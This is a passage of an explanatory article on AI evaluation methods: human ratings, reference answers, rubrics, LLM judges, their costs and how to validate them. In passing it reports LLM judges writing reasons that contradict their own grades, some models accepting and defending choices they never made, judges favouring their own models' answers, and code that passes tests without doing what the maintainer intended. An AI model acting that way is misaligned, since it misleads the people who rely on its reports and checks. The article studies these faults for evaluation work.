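People marked many additional errors even when they reviewed their own lists, so a second look seems to help mainly by catching what the first one missed. The figures for automatic systems are so high partly because these systems had marked far fewer errors at first.

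Nobody has a perfect list of the errors in a translation, so Riley and colleagues measured rating quality by whether separate groups of raters agreed more after revising. In one English-to-German comparison, agreement on which of two translations was better, or that they were equal, rose from 57% to 66%, and for Chinese to English it rose from 53% to 57%. The text the groups marked also overlapped more. Some of that overlap may come from marking more text, but this doesn't readily explain the better agreement on rankings. The groups didn't see each other's marks, so copying can't explain the increased agreement either.

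A risk of revision is that people accept what is already there. Riley and colleagues planted false "major" error marks on words that none of the original raters had marked. On average, raters left 13% of these marks unchanged in Chinese to English and 25% in English to German. One rater left 79% unchanged. An evaluator who uses revision should therefore plant a few false error marks and check each rater's results separately.

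Starting from automatic marks still brought raters closer to the revised human marks than starting from nothing in every comparison but one, which was a tie. But *AI-Assisted Human Evaluation of Machine Translation* (2024), which applies the same idea to ESA, notes that raters may also overlook an error because the software has not highlighted it.

### Reasons inferred from ratings

Most collections of ratings contain no reasons at all. Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Through the Judge's Eyes*, tried to reconstruct them:

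1. A reasoning model reads the item and the rating instructions, and writes 16 separate chains of reasoning, each ending in a rating.
2. A program discards every chain whose rating differs from the human one.
3. It keeps the first chain that remains as a stand-in for the rater's thinking.

Zhang and colleagues used the results to train small LLM judges with 8 billion parameters. For one judge, the average correlation with human ratings (Kendall's tau) rose from 0.20 to 0.28 across eight tasks, such as rating essays, translations and chatbot replies. Training on the ratings alone left it at 0.19, so the gain came from including the reasoning.

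They also used the inferred reasoning to rewrite the rating instructions. A model summarised common steps into a procedure and turned typical criticisms into a more detailed scale. The original scale for the complexity of a short story described a 2 as "somewhat simple with few elaborate elements". The new scale specifies that the elements are underdeveloped, fragmented or disconnected. With the new instructions, the average correlation between four larger models' ratings and people's ratings rose from 0.32 to 0.36, and the models agreed more with one another. These gains are modest, and the correlations are still low.

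The method did worst at judging how engaging a story is, where training cut the small judge's correlation with human ratings from 0.28 to 0.05. Zhang and colleagues tentatively attribute the drop to a lack of good examples. Engagement is also the most personal of the qualities they tested, so raters may share less reasoning for the method to recover.

None of this shows that the inferred reasons are the ones the raters had, and Zhang and colleagues did not set out to test that. The filter is weak evidence, because a model that picked ratings from 1 to 5 at random would match the human rating at least once in 16 attempts with probability

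$$1-\left(\tfrac{4}{5}\right)^{16} \approx 0.97.$$

In another test, Zhang and colleagues showed a model the human rating and asked it to invent an explanation. Scores produced with instructions based on these explanations also correlated better with human ratings than scores produced with the original instructions. A reason can apparently be useful for training or instructions without being anyone's actual reason. But an evaluator shouldn't use inferred reasons to find out why raters disagreed, especially since the study excluded the items raters disagreed on most when individual ratings were available.

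### Same ranking, different faults

People can agree on which systems are better while marking mostly different errors. In the study by Kocmi and colleagues, the ESA raters ranked nearly 95% of system pairs in the same order as the experts, but their marks covered only about 29% of the errors the experts marked. The experts marked about seven times as many errors as the ESA raters did. The rankings can still agree because, over many passages, raters who each notice only some of the errors will notice more of them in a worse system's output.

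Even the same rater often marks different errors the second time. When Kocmi and colleagues had MQM raters repeat their work after two months, only 29% of the errors overlapped at all with an error from the other round, and 12% also matched in severity and category.

*Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (Almaghout, Federmann and Gao, 2026) found similar problems in larger collections. In the MQM data from the 2023 WMT competition, agreement between people on error spans had an F1 of only 0.51, even though a single shared character counted as a match. F1 was 0.45 for major errors, 0.33 for minor ones, and 0.19 for "awkward" wording, where the category also had to match. Agreement on scores was often poor too, with Krippendorff's alpha below 0.667 for nearly all language pairs.

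The clearest exception was English to Egyptian Arabic, where alpha exceeded 0.90. About 60% of those translations were in Modern Standard Arabic rather than Egyptian, and the raters followed an instruction to score such translations zero. People evidently can agree on both a fault and its weight when the fault is obvious and the instructions specify the penalty.

Developers can use marked errors from many passages to learn what a system tends to get wrong. One rater's marks on one passage are less informative. Each mark shows a possible error to check, but unmarked sentences may also contain errors.

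### Stated reasons and real ones

Asking raters for reasons might change their ratings. Kocmi and colleagues argue that marking errors first prepares raters to give a more accurate score. Their ESA scores matched the experts' ranking better than scores from an earlier evaluation in which raters marked nothing. But the earlier evaluation took place separately, with different raters, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of marking. A better test would randomly assign raters to score with or without giving reasons, and plant known errors to see which group's scores reflect them.

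There is stronger evidence that people can give reasons that didn't drive their choices. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) describes an experiment in which the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson asked people to choose among four identical pairs of stockings. People chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost, but they explained their choices by differences they thought they saw, and none of them mentioned position.

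Wu ran a related experiment with AI replies. Fifty people each chose the better of two replies 20 times. After four of these choices, Wu showed them the reply they had rejected, described it as their choice, and asked them to justify it. They did not point out the swap 91% of the time. One person chose an explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star, then praised the accuracy of the other reply, which describes Lucifer as a planet.

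The 91% figure overstates how unreliable written reasons are. Only 21% of the justifications drew on the content of the swapped reply. Another 35% fitted the reply the person had originally chosen, and 36% were too vague to fit either, like "Good response. I like it". Many of the preferences were probably weak, since participants' choices matched the data set's existing labels only 56% of the time. Still, about one in five justifications was invented, which is too many to treat written reasons as reliable reports of a rater's thinking.

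For most purposes, a written reason is useful even if it isn't what prompted the score. If a shop's employee gives an AI reply a low rating and writes "wrong, the limit is 30 days", the shop can check that against its policy. A customer's reason such as "the tone put me off" is harder to check, and the shop should look for the same complaint from other customers before it rewrites its replies.

### Explanations from LLM judges

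LLM judges write fluent reasons for every grade, but fluency is not evidence that the grade is right. In the Thai study, GPT-5.4 Mini regularly wrote that an essay's reasoning was wrong or incomplete and then put the essay in the category for good reasoning because its conclusion was correct. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote coherent legal analyses but gave each of the 15 answers either 3.5 or 7.5.

Judges also make mistakes about what an answer contains. For the second essay, Claude 4.6 Opus gave credit for an argument based on Section 1023/1, while Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro wrote that the essay did not explicitly cite that section. At least one of these statements is wrong, yet Claude and GPT both gave the essay a 7. For the first essay, all three judges gave credit for using Section 1023, which the published translation never mentions by number.

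A model judge can even argue fluently for the opposite of its own verdict. Wu told 15 models, most from 2025 or earlier, that they had preferred the reply they had rejected. Nine almost always corrected the false claim, but the other six accepted it in 4% to 33% of cases. In a pilot test, DeepSeek-V3 called one reply "unhelpful and repetitive", then praised it as focused and clear after being told that it had preferred that reply.

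A program can catch some of these faults by checking that any words or section numbers a judge cites appear in the answer. It should search for the words themselves rather than rely on the positions the judge gives, because Almaghout and colleagues found that at least 80% of the positions their models gave for error spans didn't match the text the models had quoted. To establish whether the quoted words are wrong, someone has to compare them with the source, the policy or the statute.

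## What does each kind of label cost?

The shop can use one reference answer to check every version of its assistant, but it has to pay for new ratings whenever the replies change. References should therefore be cheaper in the long run, unless writing one costs far more than judging a reply or the shop can't use it for long.

### The break-even point

Suppose a reference costs $R$ to write, and each automatic comparison with it costs $g$. A rating costs $c$, and $K$ people rate each reply. For one question and $S$ versions of the assistant, references cost $R + gS$ and ratings cost $KcS$. References are therefore cheaper once

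$$S > \frac{R}{Kc-g}.$$

Suppose, with invented prices, that a reference answer costs 60 dollars, comparing a reply with it costs 2 cents, and a rating costs 4 dollars, with three raters per reply. Testing five versions then costs 60.10 dollars per question with references and 60 dollars with ratings. With a sixth version, references become cheaper, at a total of 60.12 dollars per question compared with 72 dollars for ratings.

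The number of questions doesn't affect the break-even point, because it multiplies both sides. Since $g$ is usually tiny, the break-even point depends mainly on the ratio of the cost of writing an answer to the cost of judging one, divided by the number of raters. The formula accounts only for cost. Comparing a reply with a reference may be cheap, but it can't detect rudeness.

### Prices for expert work

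OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) tests models on professional work from 44 occupations, such as preparing spreadsheets and slides. It estimates that an expert needs 404 minutes on average to produce the finished work, at a cost of 361 dollars. An expert's first review of a model's version takes 109 minutes and costs 86 dollars. The dollar figures use median American wages, so they are probably too low for the experts in the study, who had 14 years of experience on average.

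Writing therefore costs only about four times as much as judging. With three graders per output, a reference that could replace the graders would save money once a second system was evaluated. But professional work has many acceptable forms, and OpenAI's automatic grader agreed with experts 66% of the time, while experts agreed with each other 71% of the time. Patwardhan and colleagues don't consider the automatic grader a full substitute for experts, so they paid for both the experts' work and the grading. They collected nine gradings per task for each model, which at 86 dollars each comes to about 170,000 dollars per model for 220 tasks, though later reviews of the same task are probably quicker than the first.

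Krumdick and colleagues report that each question in their 2025 finance test took about an hour to create. Part of that hour presumably went into writing the question, which they would have needed for human ratings too, so only the work on the answer belongs in $R$.

Judging a piece of writing can be much cheaper. In *RAVEL*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2026) paid experts 10 dollars for nine scores, or about 1.11 dollars per score, and had two experts score each text. They also saved on references by taking existing professional texts and deriving an instruction that each one would fulfil.

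These references were still useful. When the team removed them from its LLM judge's prompt, the judge's agreement with the experts on which of two complete pieces was better fell from 92% to 56%. Part of that drop may have occurred because the experts used the references too, since their instructions for a gap-filling task told them to score against the reference.

Medical tests often use rubrics, which, like reference answers, are paid for once per question. *ClinConsensus* (2026) reports that 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for the 5,000 conversations in OpenAI's HealthBench. In *JHealthBench-L*, Hisada, Orimo and colleagues (2026) adapted 79 of these conversations for Japan. They budgeted about 11,000 yen (73 dollars at 150 yen to the dollar) and 60 minutes of physicians' time per conversation, roughly half of it for checking. A language model drafted the changes, and the physicians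 rewrote only 4.4% of the criteria from scratch.

Hisada and colleagues then used the rubrics to grade three answers from each of 18 models, so the physicians' work came to about $1.36 per answer. The commercial judges they tried cost 0.08 to 0.59 cents per criterion, or 1 to 8 cents per answer with about 13 criteria per conversation. The most expensive judge matched the physicians' final labels barely better than the cheapest (0.850 against 0.846 on a version of F1).

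### Time per translation

Kocmi and colleagues timed the raters in their 2024 comparison of ESA and MQM. The median time per paragraph was 29 seconds for ESA and 38 for MQM, which requires raters to categorize every error. The MQM raters earned twice the hourly wage, so an MQM rating cost about 2.6 times as much.

Harder texts take longer to rate. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reports average ESA times ranging from 23 seconds per passage (English to Ukrainian) to 101 seconds (English to Italian), with passages typically about 100 words long. These averages imply about 2,100 hours of rating across 14 language pairs, even though people rated only about half of the texts. The organisers chose the half on which the systems' translations differed most, because similar translations do little to show which systems are better.

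Automatic error marks save raters little time, because a rater who checks them still has to read the source and the translation. In *AI-Assisted Human Evaluation of Machine Translation*, the marks cut the time per passage from 58 to 52 seconds. Riley and colleagues found savings of 12% for Chinese to English and 2% for English to German. Skipping passages in which the software finds no errors saves more, up to 24% of the budget in the AI-assisted study, with almost identical results. However, errors that the software misses in those passages may go unseen.

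*Contrastive ESA* saves reading time by showing several translations of the same document side by side. In a 2026 experiment, professional translators rated ten English-to-Japanese systems, one of them a human translator, with different numbers of translations on screen:

| Translations shown at once | Seconds per passage | Average difference between two raters' scores |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77.8 | 20.0 |
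| 2 | 55.4 | 19.0 |
| 3 | 53.7 | 17.0 |
| 4 | 59.3 | 19.0 |

Showing three translations at once cut the time by 31% and brought the raters' scores closer together. The saving over ordinary ESA is probably smaller, because the new instructions and scale took 11% longer than the old ones in a separate trial with one translation at a time (167 seconds against 151). If the same difference applied here, the saving would be about 24%. A translation also scored about half a point lower on average when shown beside a stronger one, but random grouping spreads this effect across the systems.

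The method helps only when an evaluator has several outputs for the same input. If the shop releases one version of its assistant a month, it has only one new reply per question to show raters, unless it pays them to rate the old replies again.

### Checking, training and upkeep

The break-even formula assumes that every label is usable as soon as someone writes it. Let $V$ be the cost of checking a reference and $d$ the share of ratings that the evaluator discards. The condition becomes

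$$S > \frac{R+V}{Kc/(1-d)-g}.$$

Suppose checking costs 30 dollars and the shop discards 14% of its ratings, the share of all graded responses that Krumdick and colleagues dropped. References then become cheaper than ratings with the seventh version instead of the sixth. GDPval tasks averaged five human reviews each. If a review cost as much as a first grading, the reviews would cost more than the original work.

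Raters also need preparation. OpenAI required a video interview, a background check, training and a quiz. The WMT organisers replaced their usual attention checks, which they considered expensive and unreliable, with a control task that takes about an hour and is the same for every rater of a given language. These costs hardly depend on the number of replies, so they add the most per reply in small evaluations.

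Setting up the software also takes time. In *Pearmut*, Zouhar and Kocmi (2026) asked five researchers to set up a small translation evaluation. Setup took an average of 11 minutes with their own tool and 19 to 25 minutes with four others, and five attempts with the other tools failed. This is little time compared with the rating itself, but it may discourage people from running human evaluations. Zouhar and Kocmi also reviewed 82 translation papers from 2025 conferences and found that 55 reported no human evaluation, which they attribute partly to difficult tools and partly to a lack of multilingual raters.

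References need repairs even when experts wrote them. Hisada and colleagues found a HealthBench conversation in which the same advice about skipping a dose of an antidepressant could receive both −10 and +7 points. Another criterion ended mid-sentence: "Uses heavily technical terms like." Rereading all 48,562 criteria at one minute each would take more than 800 hours. Feng and colleagues compared their human references with outputs from three models and replaced 10.5% of the references because a model's output was better.

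References also go out of date. An employee can correct an outdated returns limit in a minute, but if the question and answer have leaked into a model's training data, the shop has to write a new question as well as a new reference. Partly to avoid such leaks, the WMT organisers build a new test every year from recent texts and have agencies translate them.

A reference pays for itself only if it lasts until the break-even point. With monthly releases and the invented prices, a reference that lasts a year costs about 5 dollars per version, compared with 12 dollars for ratings. If the shop has to replace the reference every three months, the cost rises to about 20 dollars.

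### Free ratings

Customers who click a thumbs-up button and visitors who vote on a public leaderboard rate outputs for free, so $c$ appears to be zero, but the evaluator gives up control over who rates and what they rate.

Suppose 900 of a shop's 1,000 replies satisfy the customer, and 2% of satisfied customers and 10% of dissatisfied ones click a rating button. The shop gets 18 positive ratings and 10 negative ones, an approval rate of 64% instead of 90%. If only 5% of dissatisfied customers click after the next release, approval rises to 78% although the replies are no better. To measure this bias, the shop has to pay someone to rate a random sample of replies.

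Customers also choose the questions. Hundreds may ask about delivery before anyone asks about returning opened headphones on day 40, so a rare but expensive mistake gets few ratings. If two versions run in different months, approval may fall only because more customers disputed returns after Christmas. Public leaderboards have a similar limitation. Zouhar and Kocmi note that voting on free-form chats, as in Chatbot Arena, doesn't suit many multilingual tasks.

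Customers can rate a reply only after receiving it, so using their ratings to test a bad version exposes them to its bad replies. These free ratings can help the shop notice problems after a release, but they don't replace testing beforehand.

### One comparison, every release or live monitoring

With the invented prices, the cheaper choice for 200 questions depends on how often the shop reuses them:

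| Use | References (dollars) | Three ratings per reply (dollars) |
|---|---|---|
| Compare two assistants once | 12,008 | 4,800 |
| Test twelve monthly releases | 12,048 | 28,800 |
| Monitor replies to 200 new live questions | 12,004 | 2,400 |

For a one-off comparison, ratings are usually cheaper, and raters can see both replies side by side. The main exception is a reference that costs almost nothing. For example, an employee can copy the returns limit from the policy in a couple of minutes. If that costs 2 dollars, the reference is cheaper than three ratings even when there is only one reply to evaluate.

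When the shop tests every release, references are usually cheaper because it can keep reusing them. Ratings cost less if many replies stay exactly the same, since an unchanged reply can keep its old rating. If only 20% of replies change with each release, references don't become cheaper until the 22nd version. But a new underlying model will probably change the wording of nearly every reply, and then the original formula applies.

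In live monitoring, a new question has no reference answer, and by the time someone has written one, the customer already has a reply. If the shop gets 1,000 questions a day, an LLM judge that can read its policy might check every reply for 20 dollars a day. For another 80 dollars, the shop could have one employee rate each of 20 randomly chosen replies, and it could also use these ratings to correct the judge's average score.

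Some live questions repeat earlier ones in different words. If 50 customers a month ask about opened headphones, one reference answer can be used for all of them, as long as the software reliably recognises the question. The shop should also write reference answers for questions that the assistant got wrong and are likely to come up again, because it can add them to the test for every later release.

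## How are ratings and references used together on one answer?

When a customer asks about returning opened headphones on day 40, the shop's reference answer can show whether a reply is right, and a rater can tell whether it is rude. To use both on the same reply, the shop has to decide whether the rater sees the reference and how much the reference and the rating each count.

### Raters who can see the reference

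The easiest way to combine the two is to show the reference to the rater. The rater who gave a 5 to the polished reply promising 60 days had never seen the shop's policy. If the reference, "Opened headphones cannot be returned after 30 days," had appeared next to the reply, the rater would probably have noticed the contradiction.

*Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz and colleagues, 2025) used this design for 1,994 answers to questions about technical support, company documents and other topics. Three trained professionals compared each answer with a reference. They scored the answer 1 if it fully addressed the question, 0.5 if it partly did, and 0 if it failed to or conflicted with the facts. The average kappa between pairs of raters was 0.80, which is high for free-text answers. But every rater saw the reference, so the study can't show how much of the agreement came from it. The raters had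 also practised on model examples and had to reach 80% accuracy in a pilot before they started.

A visible reference can also anchor raters, so that they judge a reply by how close it is to the reference. A correct reply that offers store credit may then look wrong because the reference mentions only an exchange. Indirect evidence for this risk comes from translation, where professional raters left 13% to 25% of planted false error marks unchanged. The effect may be smaller for references, which are easier to disagree with than a mark on a particular word.

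A poor reference could lower agreement among raters. Suppose the reference gives a 30-day limit, but some raters know that the shop now allows 45 days. If half of them follow the reference and half follow the policy, two raters chosen at random will give the same verdict on a reply about day 40 only about half the time. If they all follow the reference, they will all agree on the wrong verdict.

The shop can limit anchoring by having raters score tone and helpfulness before they see the reference and judge correctness. Raters should also be able to report a reference that looks wrong. To measure anchoring, the shop could give a random half of its raters an altered reference for a few replies and compare the two halves' verdicts.

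### Gates and weighted averages

The shop can also keep the two judgements separate and combine them afterwards. Let $c$ be 1 if the reply agrees with the reference and 0 if it doesn't, and let $q$ be the rating divided by 5. A weighted average gives the rating a weight of $w$, while a gate multiplies the two:

$$S_{\text{average}} = wq + (1-w)c, \qquad S_{\text{gate}} = cq.$$

These are the scores for the three original replies about headphones:

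| Reply | Rating | Average, $w = 0.5$ | Average, $w = 0.7$ | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and clear | 4 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.80 |
| Polished but wrong | 5 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0 |
| Correct but rude | 2 | 0.70 | 0.58 | 0.40 |

If an answer's score gives weight $w$ to its human rating and $1-w$ to whether it matches the reference, a wrong reply rated 1 scores $w$, and a correct but rude reply rated 0.4 scores $0.4w + (1-w)$. The wrong reply scores higher once $w$ exceeds $1/1.6$, or 62.5%, so it wins when the rating carries 70% of the weight. With a gate on correctness, a wrong reply can never beat a correct one.

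That guarantee applies to single replies, not to whole systems. Suppose one assistant is right 90% of the time with an average quality of 0.5, and another is right 70% of the time with an average quality of 0.8. If quality is unrelated to correctness, their average gated scores are 0.45 and 0.56. The second assistant scores higher even though it misinforms three times as many customers. A gate gives a wrong reply a score of zero, but a reply that promises a refund the shop doesn't owe is worse than no reply. If the shop deducts more than 0.55 points for each wrong reply, the first assistant scores higher. The shop could also set a minimum accuracy and compare ratings only among assistants that reach it.

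A gate also saves money, since nobody has to rate replies that fail it. But a mistake in the reference or the comparison lowers the score more under a gate than under an average. The judge of the fire-safety answers failed 15% of those that people considered correct. A gate would take away the whole score for each of those answers, whereas an average with $w = 0.5$ would take away half a point and leave the credit for quality. Gates therefore suit requirements that are important and easy to verify, such as the returns limit, but not a requirement to resemble one employee's product description.

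### Rubrics and HealthBench

Experts can also write criteria for a good answer instead of the answer itself. The best-known example is HealthBench, OpenAI's 2025 medical test, for which 262 physicians wrote the criteria. According to *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025), each criterion has a positive or negative point value, and a grader marks whether the answer meets it. The score is the sum of the points for the criteria the answer meets, divided by the total positive points.

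The headphones rubric gave two points for stating the 30-day limit and one for courtesy. Suppose the shop adds a criterion worth −3 for promising a return that the policy doesn't allow. The correct and clear reply then gets 3 of 3 points, the rude one gets 2, and the polished one that contradicts the policy gets 1 − 3 = −2. Any wording that states the limit earns the two points, and the penalty is large enough to cancel all the points a reply can earn.

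Physicians don't agree especially well on whether an answer meets a criterion. HealthBench includes a set of answers that physicians graded on 34 criteria shared by many conversations. Researchers measure agreement on this set with macro-F1, here the average of the F1 scores for "met" and "not met". Random guessing scores about 0.5 or less. *MeditronFO* (2026), which describes a family of medical models, reports 0.672 for physicians compared with one another. Automatic graders agree with individual physicians about as well as other physicians do. GPT-4.1, the original grader, scored 0.709 in OpenAI's own test and 0.707 when *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) repeated the test on a sample. Gemma-4-31B, a much newer open model, scored 0.698.

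Newer judges haven't changed the results much. In autumn 2026, *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch) tested five inexpensive judges on a sample of these criteria. The judges agreed with the majority of the physicians on 70% to 80% of them.

Two graders can agree with physicians to a similar degree and still give different scores. This table shows HealthBench scores for gpt-oss-120b under three graders. "Hard" is a subset of 1,000 difficult conversations, and "Consensus" counts only the 34 shared criteria.

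| Grader | Full test | Hard | Consensus |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 53.0 | 22.8 | 90.6 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 59.9 | 34.4 | 84.2 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 69.3 | 50.2 | 90.1 |

The GPT-4.1 scores come from OpenAI's own run of the model, so small differences between the first row and the others could reflect different answers. But Gemma and Qwen graded the same answers, and their scores on the hard subset differ by almost 16 points.

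This is probably because the physicians' grades cover only the shared criteria. *Does the Citation Matter?* used HealthBench rubrics to grade the AI summaries in Google's search results, and 85% of the criteria were specific to one conversation. Gemma was more lenient than GPT-4.1 on the specific criteria and stricter on the shared ones. An evaluator who checks a grader on one kind of criterion therefore can't assume it is right about the other, and can't correct its scores by adding a constant. Scores from different graders shouldn't appear in the same ranking.

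Rubrics also tend to favour long answers, because each extra sentence is another chance to meet a criterion. *MeditronFO* reports that after further training, one small model's average answer grew from 1,644 to 5,023 characters and its score rose by 16.1 points. The paper's length correction subtracts 1.47 points for every 500 characters above 2,000, which reduces the gain to 6.1 points. Some of the extra text may have been useful to patients, but the correction doesn't account for that. Criteria that deduct points for padding would address the problem more directly, but rubric writers would have to think to include them.

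A rubric lets evaluators change the standard without grading again. Advice to see a doctor may matter less in Google's summaries because they appear in search results rather than in a conversation. *Does the Citation Matter?* therefore includes a second analysis that drops the criteria about seeking care and removes their points from both the score and the maximum.

### The reference as a competitor in GDPval

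In GDPval, the reference is an expert's finished work. Other experts in the same occupation see the request, the source files and the unlabelled versions from the expert and the model, then rank the versions. The model gets no credit for resembling the expert's version, and it can rank higher by producing better work. In 2025, graders rated 47.6% of Claude Opus 4.1's work as good as or better than the expert's.

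This design avoids the main weakness of comparing texts for similarity, but it is expensive and the blinding is imperfect. OpenAI's models often used em dashes and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name, which could reveal the source of an answer.

On GDPval, agreement is 71% among experts and 66% between experts and the automatic grader. Patwardhan and colleagues calculate agreement by scoring a win as 1, a tie as 0.5 and a loss as 0, then subtracting the difference between two graders' scores from 1. Two graders who chose winners by coin toss would therefore agree 50% of the time. Experts are about 21 points above that level and the automatic grader is about 16 above it, so the grader achieves roughly three-quarters of the experts' agreement beyond chance, even though its raw rate is only 5 points lower.

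The automatic grader, which is based on GPT-5, agreed less with experts when grading the work of capable OpenAI models. Patwardhan and colleagues link this to evidence that models often favour their own answers. They also excluded 12 of the 220 public tasks because the grader could not grade them reliably, for example when grading required internet access.

Researchers have since used LLMs instead of experts as judges. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026), which estimates how much economic value AI systems produce per unit of energy, uses LLM judges to compare models' work with the experts' versions, with a rubric for each task. Three small judges agreed with one another in 72% to 77% of cases. This is close to the experts' 71%, but the two measures treat ties differently, and agreement between models is weak evidence that they would agree with experts.

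### Tests and maintainers' reviews of code

For code, automated tests serve as the reference. They check what a program does, so code written in many different ways can pass. The maintainers of a software project also care whether they can read and extend the code, and they usually review a proposed change before they merge it into the project.

*Research Update* (2025), from METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, found on 18 tasks that AI agents often wrote code that worked but that a project couldn't use without changes, because of missing tests, poor formatting or low quality. In 2026 METR ran a larger comparison on SWE-bench Verified. Four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 AI-written changes and 47 human-written ones without knowing which were which. Nearly all of the AI changes had already passed the tests, which screened them before human review.

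The projects had already merged the human-written changes, yet the maintainers accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so that 34% became 50%. The adjusted acceptance rates were on average 24 points below the models' test scores, compared with 35 points before the adjustment. Even after the adjustment, maintainers would not have merged about half of the changes that passed the tests.

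Dividing by 0.68 assumes that the maintainers never accept a bad change. If they accept 10% of the bad ones, an acceptance rate of 34% implies that

$$\frac{0.34-0.10}{0.68-0.10} \approx 41\%$$

of the changes are good, so METR's adjustment may be generous to the models. The 68% is also uncertain by about 13 points either way, because it comes from only 47 changes.

This gap reflects problems with both style and correctness. The maintainers rejected some changes because the code was verbose or ignored the project's conventions, and others because they broke something else or didn't solve the original problem. Tests can therefore miss incorrect code, and a reviewer who looks only at style won't find it.

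METR also checked whether the tests rejected valid changes by having maintainers review 31 changes that had failed, covering 27 problems. The tests had rejected a valid change for only one of these problems. OpenAI explains that such errors can occur because programmers write the tests in a proposed change to check that specific change, not to accept every valid solution.

METR tested models up to Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, and gave them one attempt with no feedback. Human programmers usually revise a change after a review, so the results are weak evidence of how useful a model would be as a colleague.

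### FrontierCode

Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, built a test around the same question of whether a maintainer would merge a change. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan et al., 2026) describes the first version, released in June. More than 20 maintainers wrote 150 tasks and their grading criteria, spending over 40 hours on each task. They labelled each criterion as a blocker or a non-blocker. A solution that fails any blocker scores 0, and any other solution gets a weighted share of the rubric's points.

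One task was to create a function called LOG_WARNING and use it for every warning that a program prints. For warnings several lines long, Claude Opus 4.8 sent only the first line through the new function and printed the rest directly. The user sees the same text either way, so a test of the output would pass. But if a programmer later changed LOG_WARNING to write to a file, only the first line of each of these warnings would go there, and the rest would still be printed. The maintainer had marked correct use of the function as a blocker, so the model's solution failed.

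When tests demand a particular function name, FrontierCode also has a language model change them to match the names in the solution, then runs them as usual. This lets more valid solutions pass, but the model could change a test so that it misses a real error, so evaluators need to check its edits.

In October 2026, Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) introduced larger tasks from more projects and stricter criteria for correctness, design and thoroughness. It kept the rule that failing a blocker means a score of 0. These are the scores that Cognition published for six models on both FrontierCode 1.1 and 2.0:

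| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% | 24.3% |

These models' scores are less than 8 points apart on the older version and almost 22 apart on the newer one. SWE-2 falls from third place to last. The stricter criteria may explain part of this, but the tasks changed too. On average, the reference solutions in the newer version change 89% more lines of code.

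FrontierCode's maintainers wrote their criteria in advance, so its grades predict their decisions rather than record them. Grading this way is consistent and takes little work, but it holds every solution to one maintainer's view of what should block a change. METR's maintainers turned down almost a third of the changes that their own projects had merged, so another maintainer might well have accepted the LOG_WARNING solution and asked for a small correction.

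Errors in blockers also accumulate. If a task has ten blockers and each wrongly fails a good solution 3% of the time, independently of the others, only $0.97^{10} \approx 74\%$ of good solutions pass all ten. Cognition could directly measure how often good solutions fail by having other maintainers review a sample of solutions without seeing the scores, as METR did.

### Validating a judge on human ratings

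All of these designs cost less if an LLM judge does the comparing, provided that someone has tested the judge, usually by having people grade a sample of the same answers.

Han and colleagues tested 54 judges, most of them now old, against three human raters. They argue that a high correlation isn't enough to show that a judge agrees with people, because a judge that scores every answer 0.3 points too low can correlate almost perfectly with them while rarely giving the same score. Thirty-six judges had a correlation of at least 0.80 with the average human score, but only 27 also agreed with individual raters at least about as well as the raters agreed with one another. The comparison with human agreement is inexact because the normal range for people comes from only three pairs of raters.

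*An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) checks its automatic grader more carefully but sets a weak pass mark. Three senior physicians who had not worked on the rubrics graded 159 answers without seeing one another's verdicts or the grader's. Each physician's verdicts were compared with those of the other two, and a fourth physician settled disagreements between those two. The grader passes if its macro-F1 is no lower than the physicians' lower quartile, or if its 95% confidence interval includes their average. A smaller sample makes the second condition easier to meet because it widens the interval. All the answers came from one model, so the grader might do worse on answers in another style.

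A second LLM judge is a poor substitute for people because it may make the same errors as the first. Rao and Callison-Burch examined the errors that Jev, a decision model, made with the most confidence. The other judges gave the same wrong answer as Jev 96% of the time, compared with the roughly 50% expected if their errors had been independent.

A judge that makes known errors can still help estimate a system's average score, because a few human ratings can correct its bias over a whole test set. This correction doesn't fix the judge's mistakes on individual replies.

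### Control answers

Evaluators can also test a judge on answers whose correct score they already know. *GPBAM* (Zubaer, Wendlinger and colleagues, 2026) did this for 81 practice cases from a German law course. Each case requires a full legal opinion and has a reference solution of about 7,000 words. Three LLM judges compare a model's opinion with the reference section by section, and the median of their scores is used. The judges are told to accept a departure from the reference only if it is legally sound.

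For every case, the team submitted three control answers. The reference solution scored 100 every time, while the solution to a different case and a copy of the case facts both scored 0. The solution to a different case is the more informative of the two that scored 0, because it is well-written legal prose that answers the wrong question, and a judge impressed by professional style would have given it some points.

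Zubaer and colleagues point out that these are the easy cases, and that the controls don't show whether scores in between are right. Two results suggest that they may not be. The judges ranked the 32 tested models almost identically, but their average scores for Claude Opus 5 were 70, 74 and 90. When Claude Opus 5 regraded 21 opinions by other models, it agreed with the panel about the weak ones but was stricter about the better ones. It seems to have penalised invented legal provisions and reversed conclusions more heavily than the panel did.

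This benchmark has no human grades, so nobody knows which judge grades more like a qualified examiner. BenGER, a similar German benchmark, compared its judge with human markers and found a kappa of 0.60. Human grades are also an imperfect standard for law exams. Zubaer and colleagues cite a study in which many markers graded the same answers, and the harshest and most generous marks differed by an average of 6.5 points on an 18-point scale.

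Controls of intermediate quality would make a harder test, and FrontierCode's authors write these for every task. They try to get a lazy or wrong solution past the criteria, and they write a valid solution that differs from the reference to see whether it fails. They also write four solutions meant to score at different points between 0 and 100%. The shop could do the same on a small scale:

| Control reply | Correct verdict |
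|---|---|
| The reference answer itself | Pass |
| The reference answer to a question about delivery | Fail |
| "Opened headphones cannot be returned after 50 days." | Fail |
| "Sorry, you're ten days too late to return them." | Pass |
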